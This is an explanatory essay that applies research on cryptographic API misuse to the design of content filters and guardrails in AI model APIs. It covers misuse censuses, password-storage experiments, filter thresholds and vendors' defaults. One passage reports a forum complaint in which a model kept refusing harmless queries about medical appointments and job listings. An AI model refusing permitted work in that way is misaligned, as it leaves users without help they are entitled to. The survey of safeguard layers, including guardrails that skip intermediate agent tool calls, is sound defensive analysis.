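# What studies of cryptographic API misuse teach about designing content filters and guardrails for developers

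## What are cryptographic APIs and content filters, and why compare them?

Cryptographic API misuse is a programming error in which the code runs and does what its author wanted, but calls an encryption, password-storage or certificate-checking interface in a way that removes the protection the interface is meant to give. Since about 2012, researchers have measured how often ordinary programmers make such errors and tested which interface designs reduce them. Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, now offer the same kind of programmer content filters, which block harmful prompts or answers, and guardrails, which programmers attach to their own applications. These protections have almost no technology in common with encryption, but programmers are in a similar situation when they use either, so the older research is relevant to the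 newer interfaces.

### APIs, libraries and defaults

An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions, settings and messages through which a program uses a library or an online service. A library is ready-made code that a programmer builds into a program. To encrypt a file, a program typically calls a library's encryption function and passes it the file, a secret key and some settings. The programmer has to supply some settings, while others have a default, the value used when the programmer doesn't supply one.

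In *I Do and I Understand. Not Yet True for Security APIs*, Lo Iacono and Gorski (2017) sort security APIs by how much the programmer must already know. Primitives, such as ciphers, are flexible building blocks that take expertise to assemble well. Controls, such as a ready-made secure connection or login system, are less flexible but have that expertise built in. Lo Iacono and Gorski class input filtering as a control that needs no cryptography, so a content filter fits their classification.

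### Four pieces of cryptography

Much of the encryption in everyday software starts from a block cipher, a function that uses a key to scramble a chunk of data of one fixed size. The standard cipher, AES, takes blocks of 128 bits, which is 16 bytes or 16 plain characters. Longer data needs a mode of operation, a rule for applying the cipher again and again. The simplest mode is Electronic Codebook (ECB), which encrypts every block separately. With $P_i$ for the $i$-th block of the original text, $C_i$ for the encrypted block and $E_K$ for the cipher under key $K$:

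$$C_i = E_K(P_i)$$

If two employees in a payroll file both have the 16-byte record `SALARY=00050000;`, ECB encrypts both records to the same 16 bytes of ciphertext. A thief without the key cannot read the figure but can see that the two employees earn the same. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, add that unless a separate mechanism protects the file's integrity, an attacker can substitute ciphertext blocks without affecting the decryption of neighbouring blocks. An employee could therefore paste a better-paid colleague's block over his own, and the program would decrypt the file without error.

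Other modes break up the repetition by mixing in something that changes. In Cipher Block Chaining (CBC), the program combines each block with the previous encrypted block, using the bitwise operation XOR (⊕), before it encrypts. The opening block has no predecessor, so the program combines it with an initialization vector (IV), an extra block that serves as a starting value:

$$C_1 = E_K(P_1 \oplus IV), \qquad C_i = E_K(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$$

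The two salary records now have different ciphertexts. The IV need not be secret, but in CBC it must be fresh and unpredictable for every message. If a programmer uses sixteen zeros as the IV every time, the code still works, but any two files that begin alike will have ciphertexts that begin alike. ECB takes no IV, and Mouha and Dworkin say this makes it the easiest mode to implement. They find it "perhaps not surprising" that the US vulnerability database has many entries for ECB, including for the meeting software Zoom and the cryptographic library Bouncy Castle.

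Passwords need a different tool. A website should not store them in readable form, so it stores a hash of each one, the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches, but two additions make this harder. The first is a salt, a random value, different for each user, that the site mixes into the password and stores beside the hash. The thief must then attack each user separately and cannot use tables computed in advance. The second is a slow hash function, which makes every guess take longer but adds only a fraction of a second to a legitimate login. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters. A machine that tests ten billion a second can try them all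 in 21 seconds, but if a slow function limits it to ten thousand a second, it needs eight months.

The last piece is certificate validation, which checks that a server is the one it claims to be. The server presents a certificate, a file that ties a host name to a cryptographic key and carries the signature of an issuing authority. The program must check that the signature leads back to an authority it trusts and that the host name in the certificate matches the one it set out to reach. If it skips the host-name check, an attacker can pose as a bank with a genuine certificate for a domain they own, and if it skips the signature check, they can write the bank's name into a certificate and sign it themselves. In curl, a widely used library for network transfers, the host-name check has its own setting, and Security Café's *When Cryptographic API Design Goes Wrong* (2015) recounts how developers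 switched it off while trying to switch it on.

### The layers around a model API

Developers who build on a commercial AI model rarely run the model themselves. Their programs send prompts to the provider, the company that serves the model, and pass the answers on to end users. Up to five kinds of protection can apply along the way.

Providers train the model itself to decline some requests. These refusals are returned as text, and filter settings do not control them, which can confuse a developer who knows only about the settings. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Mujtaba (2026) complained that requests about medical appointments and job listings kept returning an apology after he had set the filters for violence and self-harm to their most permissive level. The apology reads like the model's own, but the complaint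 alone is not enough to tell which layer produced it.

Providers also run blocks that developers cannot alter. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, along with fixed filters for prohibited content and for sensitive personal data such as national ID numbers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes always-on classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that can cut off an answer while the model is still producing it.

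"Content filter" usually means a layer that developers can adjust. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check the prompt and the answer and grade each for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Google's adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, and the developer picks a blocking level for each.

A moderation endpoint is a separate service that scores content and lets the developer decide how to use the scores. OpenAI offers one for free, and developers can also request the scores together with a generated answer. The model "still generates normally" either way, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. If the program doesn't use the scores, end users see what they would have seen without them.

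Guardrails are checks that the developer attaches to the application. Some run on the provider's machines. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how a developer defines banned topics, banned words or personal data to mask, then either attaches the guardrail to a model call by its ID number or calls it without a model. Other guardrails run inside the developer's own program. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support assistant with a check that stops requests for help with maths homework. The guide also covers agents, which are programs in which a model calls tools, such as a function that cancels an order. When several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. A tool call in between is not checked unless the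 developer puts a guardrail on the tool itself.

| Layer | What the developer can change | What the program receives when the layer acts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | Nothing directly | An ordinary answer, in prose |
| Fixed provider block | Nothing | From Anthropic, a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" |
| Adjustable content filter | The blocking level for each category | From Microsoft, an error for a blocked prompt; a finish reason of "content_filter" for a blocked answer |
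| Moderation endpoint | Everything that follows from the scores | Flags and scores, with no block |
| Guardrail in the developer's program | The check itself and where it runs | With OpenAI's toolkit, an exception that the program has to catch |

### Thresholds, false positives and broken checks

A filter needs a threshold, the score at which it starts to block. Google rates content as negligible, low, medium or high, and a developer who chooses to block "medium and above" lets negligible and low content through. The rating can describe either probability, the classifier's confidence that the content belongs to a harmful category, or severity, how much harm the content could do. A friendly insult may score high on probability and low on severity, and a historical account of a massacre may do the opposite. Raising Google's threshold blocks less content, whereas raising the filter strength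 in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* blocks more.

A filter will make mistakes wherever its threshold is set. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful material but also produces more false positives, which are harmless content that the filter blocks. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports tests of the company's moderation classifier on public text data. The measure combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged) across all possible thresholds, and a perfect classifier would score 1. OpenAI's scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.790 on hate and 0.637 on threatening harassment. These figures date from the classifier's release in September 2024 and can't be assumed to hold for other providers' filters, but they are far from the near-certainty that a correctly used cipher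 offers.

A check can also break, because a server is down or an answer comes too late. A system that fails open then lets the request through, while one that fails closed stops it. Microsoft's content filter fails open, so the request completes unfiltered and the response contains an error note that the developer's program might not read. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed when a reviewer times out.

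### Why the comparison is worth making

Few developers write a program in order to call a cipher or a content filter. They want a payroll system or a shopping assistant, and safety is a side task. Functional tests don't reveal missing protection, because they only check that ordinary input produces the expected result. A file encrypted with ECB decrypts correctly. A login page with unsalted hashes accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one, and a connection that skips certificate validation still loads the page. A chatbot with no filter answers a customer's question about delivery times as well as one with a filter. Ordinary tests quickly expose a bug in a sorting function, but these faults appear only when someone attacks the program or tests it as an attacker would.

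When protection fails, the harm falls on other people. Lo Iacono and Gorski compare a developer's security failure to an avalanche that reaches every end user of the product. But developers notice active protection right away, when validation rejects their own test server or a filter blocks an innocent prompt. So the feedback they get during ordinary work mostly discourages them from using protection.

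### Green and Smith's argument

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Matthew Smith, a usable-security researcher at the University of Bonn, made the best-known case for blaming the interface. In the outline of a discussion he led at a 2013 meeting (USENIX's *Crypto APIs*), Green had already complained that popular libraries offer programmers numerous choices, many of them insecure, and that even experienced developers routinely pick dangerous combinations.

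Green and Smith (2016) argue in *Developers are Not the Enemy!* that designers of security APIs should treat normal developers, rather than cryptographers, as their main customers. They note that researchers had spent more than a decade making security mechanisms usable by ordinary people and had come to accept that a system should tolerate its users' mistakes. Library designers had not extended this tolerance to programmers, whom they regarded as experts who should know better. Green and Smith reply that a typical software engineer cannot be expected to know every pitfall in cryptography or user authentication, and that many recent security incidents came from developers' mistakes.

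Much depends on whether the designer can make the developer's choice for them. With ECB this is easy, since hardly any application is better off with it, and one expert can settle the question for thousands of programmers. It gets harder as applications differ. Lo Iacono and Gorski worry about the programmer whose needs no ready-made control fits, and who then has to build one from primitives, which is where the danger was to begin with. Green and Smith's own list of ten principles makes room for this concern, as the summaries in H-BRS's *Usable Crypto APIs* and in Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019), in *Usability Smells*, show:

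1. Build cryptography into standard APIs, so that most developers never have to touch a cryptographic one.
2. Make the API powerful enough to meet both security and non-security requirements.
3. Make it easy to learn without cryptographic expertise.
4. Fit the way the developer already works.
5. Make it easy to use without documentation.
6. Make it hard to misuse, and let incorrect use cause visible errors.
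7. Make defaults safe and never ambiguous.
8. Offer a testing mode, in which developers can reduce security for convenience.
9. Make the code that uses the API easy to read, maintain and update.
10. Help with whatever the end user has to see, because few developers can explain a security failure and good warnings are hard to write.

Some of these principles conflict. A testing mode, for example, officially lets developers turn off protection, and a program can ship with it still on. The principle of visible errors is perhaps the hardest to meet, because ECB, the constant IV, the unsalted hash and the missing host-name check, all the examples of misuse above, run without any error or warning.

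The principles are informed advice rather than experimental findings. *Don't forget your classics* (2021) points out that they build on general guidance for API design that the software engineer Joshua Bloch published in 2006. Patnaik and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had yet validated the principles. In their own attempt to do so, they collected 2,491 questions about seven cryptographic libraries from the programmers' help site Stack Overflow. They sorted the 2,317 relevant questions into 16 kinds of difficulty, such as missing documentation, and traced these to principles that the libraries did not follow. They also found difficulties that the principles did not cover.

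That is decent evidence about where programmers get stuck but weaker evidence about misuse, because programmers ask for help when something does not work, and insecure code usually works. Researchers had to examine programs directly to count the errors nobody asks about.

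## How often do developers misuse cryptographic APIs?

Misuse is practical to count in Android apps because anyone can download a finished app and take it apart. For *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), Egele, Brumley and colleagues collected 145,095 apps from Google's store between May and July 2012 and looked for calls to Java's cryptographic functions. Thousands of apps contain the same advertising and gaming libraries, so the researchers excluded any app whose only such calls came from eleven common libraries, which left about one app in ten. Their tool, CryptoLint, analyzed 11,748 of these and ran out of time or memory on the other 3,400 or so.

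CryptoLint uses static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. It finds each call that sets up a cipher or a key, then traces backwards to see where the call's values come from. If a key can only come from text written into the program, the tool reports a constant key, which anyone who downloads the app can extract. Egele and colleagues gave the tool six rules and held that an app that breaks any of them "cannot be secure". Besides the rule against constant keys, two rules forbid the block-cipher mistakes described earlier, ECB mode and a constant IV. Two more require apps that derive a key from a password to use a random salt and at least 1,000 rounds of hashing. The sixth forbids a fixed seed, or starting value, for the random number generator, since the "random" output could then be the same on every phone.

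| Mistake | Apps | Share of 11,748 |
|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 7,656 | 65% |
| Constant encryption key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Constant IV in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Fewer than 1,000 rounds of hashing | 1,636 | 14% |
| Fixed seed for random numbers | 1,629 | 14% |
| Constant salt | 1,574 | 13% |

In all, 10,327 apps (88%) broke at least one rule, and more apps broke exactly two than broke exactly one.

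Three quarters of the apps that used ECB did so by default. A programmer who requested "AES" without naming a mode got ECB, and the documentation did not mention this. This default affected 5,656 apps, almost half of those CryptoLint analysed. The 1,932 apps with constant IVs had instead overridden a safe default, since Android's library generated a random IV whenever the developer supplied none. Egele and colleagues do not explain why, but whoever decrypts a message needs the same IV, and a constant saves the trouble of storing it.

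They also followed one open-source password manager through two years of versions, as its developer tried to fix the encryption and made a new mistake each time. He first used ECB and put two random bytes in front of each password to hide repetition, which protected only the first block. He then switched to CBC but hard-coded the IV. Later versions generated the IV at random, but with Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the cryptographic one.

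### Whose code contains the mistake?

Much of an app is code that its developer did not write. *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications* (Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov, 2018) applied the same six rules to 10,990 of the 2012 apps and to 117,320 apps drawn at random from the store in 2016. Its tool, BinSight, also records whether each call is in the app's own code or in a library. In the 2012 apps, the study found 249 libraries beyond the eleven that Egele and colleagues had excluded.

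The share of apps that broke a rule changed little, from 94.5% of the 2012 apps to 92.4% of the 2016 apps. But the app's own code contained a mistake in only 21% of the 2012 apps and 5% of the 2016 apps. In nine out of ten flagged apps from 2016, the mistakes came only from libraries.

The Google Play software kit was the only reason 50,015 apps were flagged in 2016, or 56% of all those flagged that year. It used a constant key and a constant IV, which breaks two rules. Muslukhov and colleagues found that the library was decrypting a small piece of its own program, with the key stored beside the encrypted text. Google was making its code harder to read, and no user's data depended on the encryption. The researchers call such a case a functional false positive, meaning that the code breaks the rule but nobody is less secure. Without that library, the share of flagged apps in 2016 would fall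 from 92% to about 40%.

The two teams even disagree about the same code. Google's advertising library encrypted a phone's location with a constant key before sending it. Egele and colleagues judged that this undermined the encryption. Muslukhov and colleagues noticed that the data travelled over a connection that was already encrypted, so the constant key did not help an eavesdropper.

The share of apps with at least one mistake also rises quickly with the number of calls each app makes. About 28% of individual calls broke a rule in both years, and an average app in the 2016 set made about nine calls. If each call had an independent 28% chance of being wrong, 95% of apps would contain at least one bad call. Calls are not independent, so the close match with 92.4% is partly luck, but the calculation shows how about 90% of apps can contain a mistake even when most calls are fine.

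The trend since 2012 is mixed and hard to interpret. Among apps that used a cipher, the share using ECB mode fell from 77% to 30%. Among apps that used CBC mode, the share with a constant IV rose from 32% to 96%. That rise came mainly from libraries, while the apps' own code improved. Much of it may come from the spread of one harmless library, the Google Play kit, which was absent from the 2012 apps.

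### Watching apps run

Static analysis can raise alarms about code that never runs. In *CRYLOGGER* (2021), Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and colleagues instead ran 1,780 of the most popular Android apps, from 33 categories. They altered Android's cryptographic library to log the values apps passed to it, sent each app 30,000 random taps and other events, and checked the logs against 26 rules.

Some of the results are too uniform to be of much use. Nearly all the apps used a broken hash function (99.1%), and nearly all used a random number generator unfit for cryptography (99.7%), but the log doesn't show whether the hash protected a password or only labelled a file. It is more worrying that 36% of the apps used badly generated keys and 31% reused the same pair of key and IV. The method also misses some misuse, since the random taps reached only about a quarter of the lines in the apps' own code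 in a trial on 150 apps.

Piccolboni and colleagues then reverse-engineered 28 apps by hand, spending about six hours on each, and judged 14 of them vulnerable. One was a password manager that generated its keys from a constant seed, so an attacker could work them out. The 50% rate may not hold for apps in general, because the team chose half of the 28 for being popular and having the most violations. Even if all 28 had been chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds.

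They also wrote to 306 developers, and ten gave useful feedback. Several replied that the badly encrypted data never left the phone, so an attacker who could read it must already have defeated the phone's own protections. One team admitted that its problem was real and said it had reused keys and IVs because fresh ones made the app crash.

### How many alarms are worth acting on?

Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) studied 936 open-source Java applications, developed mainly by company employees, in *To Fix or Not to Fix*. Of the 210 that used cryptography, 185 (88.1%) contained at least one misuse. That rate is almost the same as the Android figure, although the tool and its rules were different.

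At least two people reviewed each of 157 randomly chosen alarms. For 31 of them, the reviewers could not tell what problem the tool had flagged. They judged 93 of the other 126 (74%) correct, meaning the code did break the rule. But 22 of these flagged passwords held as text strings, which Java cannot wipe from memory on demand. Developers often can't avoid that, because other interfaces supply the password as a string. Another eight concerned loops that might never run. That leaves 63 alarms, half of the 126. The reviewers also found nine alarms in code with no security purpose, such as a hash used to check whether an array had changed, and 13 mistakes that programmers had planted, for instance to test security tools. If none of these groups overlap, 41 alarms were worth acting on, about a third of the 126.

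Wickert and colleagues rate 43% of the misuses as high severity, but they rated each type of mistake without looking at what the application did, so a constant key in a demonstration program counts the same as one in a bank's software. Of the 55 misuses they reported to maintainers, 22 drew a reply. One project fixed the problem, and 15 answered that it didn't matter in their case. Maintainers have reasons to play down their own bugs, so these replies are weak evidence that the misuses were harmless, but they are good evidence of how developers will respond to such alarms. In *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild*, Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020) found that 85% of the cryptographic APIs in hundreds of Java projects were misused. When they discussed the findings with maintainers, they also learned that the context often mattered, and they warn against blaming developers blindly.

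Some alarms are false. *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two research tools on 3,489 open-source Android apps and a third on the firmware of routers and similar devices, and traces the false alarms to their causes. Of one tool's 1,510 alarms about too few rounds of hashing, 1,438 were false because the tool confused successive uses of the same variable. Another tool wrongly required a fresh random IV for decryption, which has to use the IV from the original encryption.

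Other alarms came from rules that are too broad. Google's Tink library calls ECB on single blocks to build safer modes. An old Microsoft login protocol requires weak ciphers, so an app developer who wants to support it has to use them. One tool raised 9,042 alarms about ordinary random numbers, including those a media player uses to pick the next track. Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for likely false alarms, so their percentages do not give an error rate for such tools in general. They also found that tools missed real misuse. One tool flagged short RSA keys only if the length was an even number, so a 1,023-bit key passed.

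The 88% figure holds up as the share of apps containing code that breaks a textbook rule, and other teams using other tools have found about the same. For the 2012 apps, it falls to about a fifth when counting only apps whose own developers made the mistake. The most important number is the share of apps with a flaw an attacker could use, which these studies estimate poorly. A quarter to a half seems a fair guess, but the only team to check whole apps by hand looked at 28.

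The censuses also miss some misuse, which lowers their estimates. CryptoLint detects a constant IV but not one that changes predictably. It cannot detect ciphers that developers wrote themselves, and its six rules do not cover certificate validation, which many developers disable. Apps that should encrypt their data but don't are not counted.

### Python against Java

If the interface causes much of the misuse, programmers with better interfaces should make fewer mistakes in ordinary work. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild*, using the 895 most popular Python projects on GitHub. Of the 155 that used a cryptographic library the study covered, 81 (52%) contained a possible misuse, a far lower share than in the Java studies.

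The 52% and 88% figures are not directly comparable, though. Only 85 of the 1,501 misuses behind the Python figure are definite. In the other 1,416, the tool could not determine what value the program passed. CryptoLint reported a constant only when it could trace the value, so its results are more comparable to the 85 definite misuses.

Five of the 155 Python projects (3%) definitely used ECB, and all five specified it explicitly. Among the 2012 Android apps, 65% used ECB, or 17% after excluding the apps that got it by default. Constant salts appeared in 9% of the Python projects and 13% of the Android apps, a difference that could be chance with only 155 Python projects.

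Library design seems to affect which mistakes developers make. The Python library cryptography steers programmers towards Fernet, a tool that chooses the cipher mode and IV for them. Wickert and colleagues found few block-mode mistakes among users of cryptography and many among users of M2Crypto, an older-style library that leaves the choice open. PyNaCl, a library built around a few safe operations, makes ECB and constant IVs impossible, and the only misuses they found with it were two constant keys. Constant keys were also the most common kind of alarm for the cryptography library. It is harder for a library to stop users from pasting a key into the source code than to choose a cipher mode for them.

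There are other explanations. The Python projects are the best known on GitHub, while the Android apps came from the whole store. The samples are also nearly a decade apart, and Android developers moved away from ECB in that time. Careful programmers may also pick safer libraries, which would make the libraries look more effective than they are. Only an experiment that assigns programmers to libraries can separate the two effects. Still, careful programmers alone would be a hard way to explain why the gaps are large where the library determines the choice and small where it doesn't.

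### What a count for content filters would have to measure

These censuses cover encryption, not model APIs, but their method would transfer. A tool could search public code for calls to a model and trace backwards, as CryptoLint does, to the blocking levels the developer set. For Google's API, it could record every category that the developer has loosened or turned off. It would also have to trace forwards, because a developer can misuse a filter by ignoring what the API returns. It would check whether the program reads the stop reason or finish reason before showing the answer, and whether it uses the moderation scores it requested or the error note that Microsoft's response includes when the filter has failed.

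Public code would show only part of how developers configure guardrails. A program that uses an AWS guardrail contains the guardrail's ID, but the filter strengths are stored in the developer's account. Many applications built on models run on a company's servers, so researchers cannot download and inspect them as they can an Android app. They could send test prompts to the finished product, but they could not tell from a refusal whether the filter or the model produced it. The providers receive the settings and know how often their filters block content or fail, and they could publish the share of customers and of traffic at each filter strength.

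Misuse would be harder to define for content filters than it was for ECB, because a crime novelist's editing tool or a hospital's note-taking system may have good reason to loosen a filter on violence. A tool that flagged every loosened filter would repeat the Java tools' error on a larger scale. Researchers would have to take a random sample of the flagged applications and ask who uses each one, what harmful content could reach them and whether another layer would stop it. They could test the last point directly by sending harmful prompts and recording what the end user would see.

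The count should also separate the developer's own code from copied templates and frameworks, and give rates per call as well as per application. Otherwise one popular starter template with its filters turned off could dominate the result, as Google's library did in Android apps from 2016.

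## Do developers turn on protection that is off by default?

Developers mostly don't turn on protection that is off by default unless somebody asks them to. The best evidence is a series of password-storage experiments that Alena Naiakshina, Matthew Smith and others began at the University of Bonn in 2017. Counts of misuse in finished apps could hardly have provided this evidence, because they leave out cases where protection is absent altogether.

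### Forty students and a registration page

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 20 computer science students eight hours to write the user registration code for a social network, playing members of the team building it. The researchers made the task long on purpose, because a short exercise about storing one password would have made the purpose of the study obvious. Here the password was one field in a form, and the students had a whole feature to get working.

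The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about the usability of Java interfaces. They also gave half of each group Spring, a web framework whose password encoder salts and hashes correctly. The rest used JavaServer Faces (JSF), where developers have to find a library or implement salting and hashing themselves. Spring's encoder is opt-in, so if the programmer never calls it, the program stores the password as typed.

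*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, ten in each combination. The study counted a solution as secure if it hashed the passwords at all.

| Secure solutions | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Spring (opt-in support) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| JSF (no support) | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

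The instruction accounts for nearly all of the difference. Of the 20 students who received it, 14 tried to protect the passwords and 12 succeeded. Without it, two tried and neither succeeded, even though ten of these students had Spring. Among students with the instruction, two more succeeded with Spring than without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Spring may still have improved the quality of the result. Naiakshina and colleagues scored each solution from 0 to 7 for its hash function, salt and number of rounds. All the successful Spring students scored 6, while the successful JSF students ranged from 2 to 6. The gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.20), but only 16 students had attempted security, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. On this evidence, whether students protected the passwords depended on the instruction,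 and the framework may have affected only how well they did it.

The group of 20 uninstructed students is also small. If one in seven such students would store passwords securely without being asked, about 5% of samples of 20 would include none of them.

Afterwards, the uninstructed students explained why they had not protected the passwords. Eight had not known that passwords need hashing and salting. Another eight gave reasons that had little to do with knowledge: security was not part of the task, working code mattered more, or they knew about hashing and salting but hadn't done it. Two believed the passwords were safe without any protection. The last two had tried and given up. One of them accidentally deleted part of a working hashing implementation, could not repair it, and handed in a version that ran correctly but stored passwords in plain text.

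Such explanations deserve some suspicion. Of the 14 students who were told to store the passwords securely and believed they had, nine said they would have done so without being told. But only two of the 20 students who were not told tried to store them securely.

Six of the 20 students who received the instruction still never attempted security, and all six blamed technical trouble elsewhere in the task. They wanted a working registration page first and ran out of time or patience. All 12 students who succeeded had copied their security code from websites, so Spring's apparent advantage in quality may come partly from the tutorials its users found.

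### Would they do it for a real client?

Of the 28 students without a secure solution, 15 said they would have written one for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested that claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). They posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired freelancers online to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site. The final sample was 43 freelancers, each offered either €100 or €200. All of them used JSF, so the study could not compare frameworks.

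Thirteen of the 21 freelancers who got the instruction hashed the passwords in the first version they delivered, compared with 4 of the 21 who did not get it. This comparison leaves out one man who had guessed that the job was a study. The difference was significant after correction (p = 0.03). Six of the 20 freelancers on the lower fee delivered a secure first version, compared with 11 of the 22 on the higher fee, but that difference could be due to chance.

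The results are worse under a stricter standard. Of the 17 freelancers who hashed in their first version, five used a single unsalted round of MD5, an old and very fast hash function that does little to stop a thief. Some freelancers used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters and which anyone can reverse. Only six of the 21 instructed freelancers scored 5 or more out of 7, compared with two of the 21 others. The publisher has since issued a correction to the paper, so small differences in these counts should not carry much weight.

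When a freelancer delivered code that stored passwords in plain text, the supposed client wrote back and asked him to store them securely. Of the 18 freelancers who received this message, 12 switched to a hash, three to Base64 and three to reversible encryption, typically within about three hours. One added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes, and another asked for €20 more. A one-sentence request from a client who knew nothing about security therefore got most of them to hash, though only four of the 12 chose a strong method.

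Naiakshina's doctoral thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), added 36 developers employed by companies, who worked with either Spring or JSF. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, and chose better parameters than students or freelancers. But as before, more of them stored passwords securely when instructed to, and they chose better parameters with Spring than with JSF. Naiakshina reports both effects as significant, whereas the 2018 tests on students gave weaker evidence for the effect of Spring.

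The company developers knew they were in a study, which might have made them more or less careful. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) describes a rerun of the freelancer experiment without the fake start-up. The participants knew it was research, and the results were similar.

Vaguely nudging developers towards security seems to do less than asking for it directly. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports an experiment with 138 developers in which writing a specification first had only a small positive effect on password storage. Many developers stored passwords badly even though they were confident and had considered a sensible range of threats. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found that even with AI coding assistants, students and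 freelancers still often neglected security unless the task asked for it.

### Protection that a framework applies by itself

These experiments show that opt-in protection fails when nobody mentions security, but none of them included a framework that hashes passwords unless the developer tells it not to, so they don't show that protection on by default succeeds. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for such a framework in 2017 and found none, probably because a framework can't easily stop a developer from writing a string to a database.

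Finifter and Wagner, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, come closer to the question. They examined nine versions of the same community website, which nine teams of three professional programmers had each built in 30 hours for a 2007 contest. Using a manual review and an automated attack tool, they found 91 vulnerabilities. They also sorted the protections in each team's frameworks into four levels:

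- Always on: the developer can't remove the protection without abandoning the framework.
- Opt-out: the protection is on until the developer disables it.
- Opt-in: the developer turns it on once, and it then covers the whole application.
- Manual: the framework offers a protective function, and the developer must call it every time.

Manual protection did badly. In 37 of the 91 cases, a manual function in a framework the team was already using would have prevented the vulnerability. In 30 cases, the team had used the right function correctly elsewhere in the same program. These programmers knew how to use the protection but forgot it somewhere, and an attacker needs only one omission.

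Finifter and Wagner contrast the 37 vulnerabilities with two that automatic protection in the team's own frameworks would have prevented, counting the first three levels as automatic. The contrast makes automatic protection look better than it should, because the frameworks rarely offered it against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people view. Most of the 91 vulnerabilities were of this kind, so teams had few chances to ignore automatic protection. The figure of two is also hard to reconcile with the paper's data on passwords, where all four teams with opt-in support stored passwords insecurely.

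Opt-in support for sessions, the mechanism by which a site remembers who has logged in, did much better. Three teams had it, and none had a session vulnerability. This is probably because a login doesn't work without sessions, so the framework's secure version is also the quickest way to get the feature running. By contrast, developers can get a login working while storing passwords in plain text. If this explanation is right, opt-in protection succeeds only where it helps the developer finish the job.

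Nine programs are too few to make this more than a hypothesis, and Finifter and Wagner call even their strongest results suggestive. Only one team had opt-out support for password storage. It stored passwords safely, but so did one team with no support. The Android censuses are better evidence that developers keep defaults, since most of the apps that used ECB did so only because it is Java's default.

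### Which model filters are on by default?

Finifter and Wagner's levels fit the model interfaces fairly well. The table shows what protection a developer had in late 2026 after signing up and sending a prompt without changing any settings. The Google entries come from its *Safety settings* (as of October 2026) and *Safety and content filters* (as of July 2026).

| Service | Protection | Default | Level |
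|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API (October 2026) | Adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual and dangerous content, and jailbreaks | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Manual: the developer sets it on each request |
| Gemini on Google Cloud (July 2026) | Adjustable filters for the first four of these | Off from Gemini 2.5 Flash on | Manual |
| Microsoft Azure | Adjustable filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | On, blocking medium severity and above | Opt-out |
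| OpenAI API | Moderation scores | Absent until the developer requests them | Manual: the developer must also act on the scores |
| Amazon Bedrock | Guardrails | Absent until the developer creates and attaches one | Opt-in or manual, depending on how the developer attaches it |
| Anthropic API | Fixed classifiers for some severe harms | On | Always on |

Only Microsoft gives its customers an adjustable filter for hate speech, harassment or adult sexual content by default, though fixed blocks and the models' own refusals still apply elsewhere. A developer who moves a chatbot from Azure to another service can lose that filter without changing any safety code.

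Google's entry can move up a level depending on the software the developer uses. In Firebase, Google's toolkit for mobile and web apps, the developer sets the thresholds once, when the program creates its model object, and they last as long as the object does. The developer therefore can't forget to set them on an individual call, which is the mistake that Finifter and Wagner kept finding.

The password experiments suggest that many developers will leave the filters off because they never consider turning them on. The inference is uncertain, since someone building a chatbot has probably heard about chatbots producing terrible responses, whereas eight of the 20 uninstructed students had never learned that passwords need hashing. Researchers could easily test it with the same design. They could ask developers to build a homework helper, tell half of them that children will use it, give half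 of each group an API with filters on by default and the other half one with filters off, and then check what a child could get out of the finished products.

### How Google's default went from medium to off

Google's adjustable filters used to be on by default. In July 2024 Google told developers that the Gemini API blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe unless they chose another level. By November 2025 Google had changed the default to "Block none" for newer stable models and kept medium for the others, but the old sentence about blocking medium and above was still on the same page. The page also still stated that developers could not turn the filters off in AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying out prompts, although the list of thresholds now included "Off". The October 2026 version fixes these contradictions and lists Off as the default for Gemini 2.5 and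 later models.

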